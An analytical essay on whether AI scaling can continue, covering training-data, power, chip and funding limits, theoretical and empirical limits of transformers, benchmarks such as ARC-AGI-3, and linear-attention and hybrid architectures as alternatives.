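Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply of human writing in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later updated with figures for 2024. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page and got about 500 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is junk, so they assumed that developers could use only 10 to 40 per cent of it without harming the model. They then allowed for training on the same text up to five times, which left the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

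The training set for Meta's Llama 3, one of the largest known in 2024, had 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On the median projection, demand for training text catches up with supply in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, demand catches up about a year earlier.

Finding more text would delay the shortage only a little, because demand more than doubles every year while the web grows by at most about 10 per cent. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private posts and messages could raise the total stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but using all of them would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words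 a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The size of the training run matters more. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of the effective stock. So Anthropic's recent models need not have come close to the limit on text in general, though a laboratory can run short of good text on a particular subject much sooner. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch thought feasible by 2030, would use about 820 trillion tokens, twice the stock, so it would need something besides fresh human text.

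One option is to train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues rely on 2023 experiments by Muennighoff's team, which found that repeating data and adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text. Muennighoff's team estimated that repetition could at most equal the effect of having 3 to 15 times as much text, but reaching the upper figure would take a very large number of wasteful passes. The estimate of 400 trillion tokens already includes a fivefold allowance for repetition, so adding the benefit again would count it twice.

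The alternative is synthetic data, which is already plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. The dispute is over "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output become more uniform and less realistic. The cause is easiest to see with rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents could not learn it.

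The example also suggests a remedy, to keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. Several studies reviewed by Villalobos and colleagues found that such mixtures reduce the damage. Checking the output also helps. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid and discard the failures, leaving working code and valid proofs that the model could not reliably produce on its first attempt. Researchers trained AlphaZero, which plays board games, and AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data of this kind. History and law have no such automatic check, and it is still unclear how far the method extends to them.

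In its 2024 study, Epoch AI speculated that generating good enough synthetic data for a larger model might take about as much compute as training it, which would double the total. Training compute has recently more than doubled each year, so this would use up less than a year's growth. But Stanford HAI found more recently that synthetic data isn't replacing real data in pretraining, which suggests that nobody has fully solved the problem of making good enough data. For text, further scaling will probably get more expensive and favour mathematics and programming. Epoch AI also thought that images, video and sound might triple the supply of training data.

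### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. The new run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power required by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by two, and longer training by three. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. The main difficulty would be getting that much power to one place. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, but 6 gigawatts is close to the full capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam.

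In 2024, one-gigawatt data center campuses were still only planned. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, now has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and would pass 6 gigawatts during 2028 if that pace continued.

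Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster still, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that it was doubling every seven months. The plans on its list imply slower growth, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, or a doubling about every ten months. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023.) Companies may announce more sites, and a developer can spread a training run over several, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra.

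Waiting time is a bigger obstacle to expanding the power supply than cost. The 2024 study projected that power infrastructure would cost only 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030, and companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years. But transmission lines take about ten years, new plants in the United States wait an average of five years to connect to the grid, and electrical transformers can take two years to arrive. A company can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, but it could hardly generate 100 gigawatts this way, and Epoch AI thought expansion on that scale would take unprecedented effort. Much of the grid capacity that will limit AI in the early 2030s therefore depends on decisions companies and governments are making now.

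### Chips and memory

Two manufacturing steps limited the supply of AI chips in 2024. One was making high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and the other was packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. The 2024 study projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and that each year's chips would be 44 per cent faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of the chips made each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times the previous year's.

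The industry has kept to that range. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth can also be uneven. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts shipments of Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second-quarter figure.

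If chip supplies keep growing at recent rates, they will not prevent the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch described in 2024, and one company could own enough chips for it before 2030. The run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's study assumed that one laboratory could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, and the total will pass 100 million in 2027 if it keeps growing at least 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It would have 20 million by late 2027 if its capacity kept quadrupling every year, or by late 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

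That company would still have to stop using most of them for anything else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens for users is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. When a developer can earn money by using every chip to answer questions, a very large training run costs it that income as well as the electricity.

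Forecasts of hardware limits have a poor record. An article in the magazine Asterisk, written when GPT-4 was the newest model, noted that processors had become 90,000 times faster in twenty years while the connection to memory had become only 30 times faster. If that continued and nobody found a way round it, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 might arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The article was right that the memory connection was a constraint, and it listed possible ways round it, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. But engineers had more ways to work around the problem than its scenario allowed.

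### Delay inside a training run

Adding chips can't speed up every part of training. The training program adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of text, and the next batch has to wait for the adjustment. Within a batch, the calculation must go through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips must exchange results at each layer.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP on 820 trillion tokens would need about 14 million batches of 60 million tokens each. To finish in nine months, it could take at most 1.7 seconds per batch. The Epoch AI researchers estimated the unavoidable delay at 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds per layer, so even a network with 1,000 layers would lose less than half a second per batch, well within the limit. The delay becomes prohibitive between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, unless developers rearrange the network of chips or find that they can use larger batches.

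Training could become less efficient well before then. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between chips starts to limit runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which the fivefold trend would reach around the start of 2028.

Developers have also been making training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and this has to stop soon. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a company planning to train for more than about nine months would do better to start later. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

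If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run in September 2035 would need about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, fifty times the top of the range for the delay limit. Current methods can sustain the historical trend to 2030, but not to 2036 unless developers change how they train models or connect chips.

### Money

Money is likely to slow growth before any physical limit does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the leading laboratories have grown so fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, while the world's has roughly tripled. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and keep quadrupling while the world triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about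 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's total.

Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Once the laboratories have used up their spare computing capacity, quadrupling computing power every year would require total spending to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would rise to over $8 trillion in 2030, or some 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

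Revenue has grown quickly enough that it could still pay for further scaling. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was still an operating loss (before depreciation) of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and that spending was growing fourfold a year.

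Three more triplings would take OpenAI's revenue past $1 trillion in 2029. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so customers could afford this if AI did a substantial part of that work. Nothing in the history of software suggests that customers will spend this much, but nothing in it suggested that OpenAI's revenue would triple from $13 billion either. Investors have to commit the money years before they know whether customers will, so scaling also depends on investors' confidence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still finds growth in every input feasible to 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

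### What happens when an input stops growing

The world's total computing power would keep growing even if spending on new data centres levelled off, because existing ones would keep running. Suppose that the computing power added each year grows 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, and that spending then stays flat while a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year. Starting with 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 13 million of them added that year, the world would have about 137 million at the end of 2027, 570 million at the end of 2030 and 3.6 billion at the end of 2036, if none wore out. Growth in the total would slow from 2.6-fold in 2027 to 1.8-fold in 2028 and about 1.5-fold in 2030.

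Flat spending would still multiply the world's AI computing power about 26-fold between 2027 and 2036, compared with nearly 20,000-fold if computing power tripled every year. Anyone used to a certain improvement each year would experience flat spending as a severe slowdown, even though no input had run out.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of his essays, Toby Ord predicted that AI progress would slow a bit in 2026, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument rests partly on the limits of scaling reinforcement learning. When it used only a small part of the training budget, a laboratory could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Early in 2026, Ord thought that about one such tenfold increase remained before reinforcement learning matched pretraining, with perhaps another after that. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the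 whole budget. Using more compute on each answer also improves results, but the costs rise steeply, and he thinks that benchmarks which ignore cost hide this.

Ord also thinks extra compute yields too little improvement. He said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This agrees with the 2020 scaling law, under which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, so six such steps halve it. Under the Chinchilla fits, 50 to 90 times the compute halves the reducible loss. The figures differ largely because reducible loss is only the loss above an estimated minimum, while the 2020 law assumes no minimum. Ord's figure therefore exaggerates how hard it is to come closer to the best possible prediction.

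*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion from the supply of compute alone. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so progress that took six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25. The flat-spending example above gives a similar result, because compute growing 1.5 times a year takes four times as long to increase by the same amount as compute growing five times a year.

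*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms multiply effective compute about threefold a year and better hardware about 1.4-fold. Together they give a tenfold gain every 1.6 years, even if investment stays fixed as a share of the economy. It also argues that researchers have twice found a new thing to scale as the old one ran down, and may do so again. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume today's methods are the last. A participant in the discussion thread also objected that a model's value might rise as fast as its cost. An AI that can do a two-day job may well be worth more than twice as much as one that can do a one-day job, because the one-day AI needs someone to supervise the handover between days.

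So far in 2026, pretraining loss has fallen faster than Ord expected, but his main forecast is for 2027 and later and can't be tested yet. The first reply is the most important one, but it is weaker than it looks because the threefold gain from algorithms may depend on growing compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build this dependence into their forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If they are right, flat spending would slow AI progress a good deal more than the shortfall in chips alone would. The slowdown would be smaller if AI systems became good enough at research to get more out of each experiment.

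## Are there things a transformer cannot do at any size?

If transformers could not do a task at any size, more chips, text and money would not help. Critics of the design have proposed several such tasks, citing evidence that ranges from mathematical proofs to experiments with children's puzzles.

### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each pass does its computation in a fixed number of stages. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that this limits the problems a transformer can solve in one pass to a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits that may get wider, but not deeper, as the input gets longer. Each gate in the circuit checks only whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, as they do in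 practice.

For example, suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a ball of a different colour. Given a list of swaps, such as "second and fifth", the task is to say where every ball ends up. Someone who follows the swaps in order has to remember only the current arrangement, one of 120, but needs one step per swap. A transformer that has to answer at once has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for ten. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), theorists widely believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any transformer that answers in one pass will fail once the list is long enough, however wide its layers are.

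The restriction disappears if the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. To produce the next arrangement, it only has to look up the last one and apply one swap, which a shallow network can do. The same paper proves that it is enough for the number of written steps to grow in proportion to the length of the list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for larger numbers of steps. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are roughly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any computer, according to *On the Expressive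 Power of Transformers* (2026).

Greater depth helps too. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps. If each round took two layers, a 40-layer network could in principle follow a million swaps without writing anything down. So when a real model loses track after a few dozen, the cause is probably what it learned in training, not the limit the theorem proves. Some other step-by-step problems have no known shortcut like this, and for those a network may need about as many layers as there are steps.

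Merrill and Sabharwal say that their result concerns exact solutions to sufficiently long inputs and does not cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output. Every chatbot does this. A system that can also run code is even further from what the theorem covers, since it can write a short program to track the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal also suspect that any design that processes text in parallel as efficiently as the transformer will have a similar weakness, so the theorem is a poor argument for switching to another highly parallel design.

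Models still struggle when they have to answer without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (2026) compares GPT models on six puzzle tests under this condition. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on five of them, in one case 36 per cent against 17 per cent, and both scored zero on the sixth.

Writing out the steps takes a lot of computation, however, which limits what is practical to run more than what a transformer can do. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons in each attention operation, and a text of a million tokens takes about 500 billion. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to length, so attention accounts for little of the total in short texts and most of it in very long ones. The same growth applies to a long chain of thought,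 because each new token attends to all the reasoning before it.

### The puzzle experiments

The theorem can't explain why models that do write out their reasoning still fail. *Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of problems seen in training, and that their mistakes accumulate as the number of steps grows. The models it tested are long obsolete, but in June 2025 a group at Apple made a similar argument about the newer reasoning models.

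*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size all the models scored close to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

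As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' performance collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, barely helped.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiment. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. At about ten tokens a move, the full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. When he asked instead for a program that prints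 the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible cases and the towers of more than 12 disks, and replied that the collapse came well within the output limit. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so moves, and with eight disks, at around move 40 of 255. Most of the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of programs because they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself, just as a teacher may set an integral that software could solve.

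*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, supports each side in part. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but it still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Once they excluded the impossible cases of River Crossing, the same model reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution was therefore a poor guide to how hard the puzzle was for the model.

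A collapse also needn't mean that a model has reached the limit of its understanding. A model that made a mistake on 1 per cent of moves would solve the five-disk puzzle 73 per cent of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 8 per cent of the time, with no change in its ability. The actual drop was sharper, and Claude sometimes went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with ten, so its error rate must have varied with the size of the puzzle. The models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, even ones they could program correctly, but an experiment on a handful of models can't show that every transformer must have this weakness.

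### Accumulating errors

Yann LeCun has long made the more general argument that a language model's answer is almost certain to go wrong if it is long enough. The model produces its answer one token at a time and can't take a token back. If each token has some chance of making the answer impossible to correct, those chances compound, as errors do over the steps of a long task.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. A model can't delete a wrong token, but it can correct the mistake in later tokens, and reasoning models do this routinely. The argument also assumes a fixed error rate. If the rate falls as models get larger or better trained, the arithmetic sets no limit that holds at every size.

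Cognizant researchers showed how far a system can get by correcting errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with over a million moves and no mistakes, using fairly small models without special training in reasoning. Each call to a model asked for a single move and included only what that move required. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and all its errors fall on one wrong answer, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

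1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If the model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, and a move is accepted once it leads by four votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is then about 99 per cent, using about four model calls per move. A single run with the same error rate and no voting would have practically no chance.

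The method depends on conditions that most work doesn't meet. People had divided the task into steps in advance, and each step was small enough that a model usually got it right. The mistakes also varied enough for voting to remove them, which it can't do when a model makes the same mistake every time.

In messier work, models still fail most long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer programs, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10 per cent of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. The longer tasks are also more complicated, so the drop doesn't measure accumulating error alone. Many failures came when the agents had to infer or keep track of something that wasn't in the instructions.

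### Invented facts

Language models sometimes make false claims with complete confidence, and some researchers argue that no amount of scaling can prevent this. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave the most informative version of the argument in 2023. It concerns facts such as people's birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. A statistician can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a body of text by counting those it mentions exactly once. If these make up 20 per cent of the birthdays mentioned, about 20 per cent of the birthdays in new text of the same kind will be absent from the old text.

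A base model that imitates its training text well will produce birthdays that were absent from that text about as often as new text does. The training text doesn't show which of these dates are true, so about 364 out of 365 will be wrong. Nearly a fifth of all the birthdays the model writes will therefore be wrong, whatever its size.

The proof applies to a base model that has to imitate its training text. It doesn't cover a model that has learned in post-training to say it doesn't know, or a system that looks up the birthday. Kalai and others argued in 2025 that models keep guessing largely because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance and don't penalize wrong answers.

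Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued more broadly in 2024 that any program that answers questions must get some of them wrong. Given any list of such programs, a mathematician can define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first program's answer, the right answer to the second question as something other than the second program's, and so on, so that every program on the list gets at least one question wrong. The argument is valid, but it applies just as well to a database or a pocket calculator, and it can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask.

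### Chollet's test

François Chollet distinguishes trained skill from the ability to adapt because he sees intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. He co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains his tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

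Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. At the end of the 2025 competition, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on the first test and 90.4 per cent on the second.

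ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring takes the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as that person earns 1 per cent for the level. Humans could solve all 135 games. The best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent, or 0.5 per cent after a later revision.

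Chollet said at the time that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within months, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, about 20 times the score of a predecessor only three months older, as the blogger Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

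Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can resume earlier work. OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official test was discarding its model's reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's response that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software made for the benchmark is not. By that rule, 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score for the system, while 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models from different companies.

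These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems can't adapt to anything new. Chollet named the ability in advance and devised the test, and ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The scores are less clear as evidence about transformers, because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works and outsiders can't say how much of its design is a standard transformer. Astra's ability to learn the games also came from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Chollet may still be right that more pretraining alone would not have produced it.

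The stronger defence of his position is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions taken in the game, and not how much a model computes between moves or how many similar games it practised on beforehand. Chollet's idea of efficiency includes prior experience. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, though nothing shows that it trained on the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra could have the same weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize itself isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

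The games are also relevant to LeCun's other main argument, that a language model can't plan because it has no world model, meaning no internal way of predicting what its actions will do. He favours systems that learn such predictions from video. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote out the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation it devised, then used them to track the state of the game and plan its moves. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models, took this as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. Astra's success counts against the claim that these systems can't build a world model at all. But the games are small, move in turns and follow exact rules, so success in them is weak evidence that these systems could model a kitchen or a building site.

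### Learning after deployment

After a model is released, its parameters normally stay fixed until the next version. A new employee may be slow in the first week and very good by the sixth month. But a model that spends a day learning how an office files its invoices will have lost all of it by the next morning, unless the system puts the day's text, or notes on it, back into the model's input.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this on a small scale. A player has to apply what it learned on one level to the next, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls continual learning. Astra's results suggest that notes and retained reasoning can work well for this within a game. Six months of work is harder, because there is too much text to reread each time, the computation needed to reread it grows with the square of its length, and someone or something has to choose what to keep. Notes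 also record rules better than skills that come from practice.

Developers could instead keep training each deployed copy on its own experience. But neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on a narrow range of new material, and the developer would have to test every altered copy for safety. These problems affect neural networks in general, so replacing the transformer wouldn't necessarily solve them. They may also matter less if companies release new versions every few months and the work is similar from one customer to another. High scores on self-contained tasks can't show how serious the gap is, because the model starts each task afresh.

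## Could another architecture replace the transformer?

Most designs proposed as replacements for the transformer are meant to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. They would matter for scaling even if they added no new abilities, because a developer could use the saved computation for a larger model, more data or longer reasoning.

### A memory that grows and a memory that doesn't

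When a transformer reads a token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder and the value like its contents. To use earlier text, the layer compares a third list, the query, with every stored key and averages the values, giving most weight to the best matches. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, side by side. The stored data grows with every token. A head whose keys and values have 128 numbers each holds 256 million numbers after a million tokens, unless the developer compresses them.

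Linear attention replaces this store with a table of fixed size. In Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, most heads keep a single matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That is 16,384 numbers, however long the text. In the simplest version, the layer stores a key k and value v by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other and adding the results to the matrix S:

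S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by a query returns a blend of the values whose keys resemble the query. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention belongs to the family of recurrent networks, which the transformer displaced.

A fixed-size memory fails at exact recall because it blends the stored values together. If all the keys are at right angles, every value comes back intact, but 128 dimensions have room for only 128 such keys. With random keys, the interference is about as strong as the right value once the matrix holds some 130 pairs. Better ways of writing to the matrix help, but a 128-by-128 matrix with 16 bits per number holds only 262,144 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so no method could recover more than about 15,800 such tokens from one head. Extra heads and layers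 raise this limit but don't remove it. Ordinary prose is predictable enough to compress, but an order number isn't, and the model has to discard information before it receives the question.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced a more careful way of writing, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The layer first looks up what the matrix already holds under the new key, then writes only the difference:

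S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) D_t S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, D_t makes old contents fade, and β_t, usually between 0 and 1, sets how completely the new value replaces the old one. If a meeting in a text is first set for three and later moved to four, the simple version returns a mixture of the two times, while this version can replace three with four.

Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next, works like KDA but has one fading rate for a whole head instead of one for each row of the matrix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. If those models were as far above the loss floor as Chinchilla, the two Chinchilla fits imply that lowering the loss by the same amount without the switch would take 1.7 to 2.1 times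 as much training compute.

State-space models come from control engineering but have almost the same design. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. Each layer updates a fixed-size state h from each input x by a linear rule, h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t. The current token determines A_t and B_t, so the layer can store a name in the state and leave out a filler word. Because the rule is linear, a chip can combine many steps in advance and train on a whole passage in parallel. Older recurrent networks could not be trained this way because they applied a nonlinear function at every step.

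In the puzzle with five cups, a transformer that answers in one pass probably can't follow an arbitrarily long list of swaps. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fixed-memory layer like Gated DeltaNet can, if β is allowed to go up to 2. When β is 2 and the key points from the second cup to the fifth, the update swaps those two rows of the matrix exactly, so the matrix always shows the current arrangement. Standard versions keep β below 1, so they can't do this.

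### Hybrids and the evidence for them

In one of the clearest comparisons, Nvidia researchers in 2024 trained a transformer, Mamba models and a hybrid of the two on the same data, each with 8 billion parameters. The pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tests but were worse at copying from the input, such as finding one person's phone number in a list. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, even though only 7 per cent of its layers were attention layers. Nvidia has since used this hybrid design in its Nemotron models.

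Zhang and colleagues used more attention, with one full-attention layer for every three KDA layers. They trained three models with the same recipe, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active per token). On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the full-attention model scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9, and the KDA hybrid 51.0. The KDA hybrid needs up to 75 per cent less memory for keys and values than the full-attention model, since three in four of its layers don't store them, and at a million tokens it generates each new token about six times as fast. The exam used short inputs, so it is a weak test of recall, but the hybrid also did well on a test with 128,000 tokens of input.

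Qwen3-Next is harder to interpret. Alibaba said that the 80-billion-parameter model matched its earlier Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost. But the new model used only 3 billion parameters per token and the old one used all 32 billion, which probably explains most of the saving.

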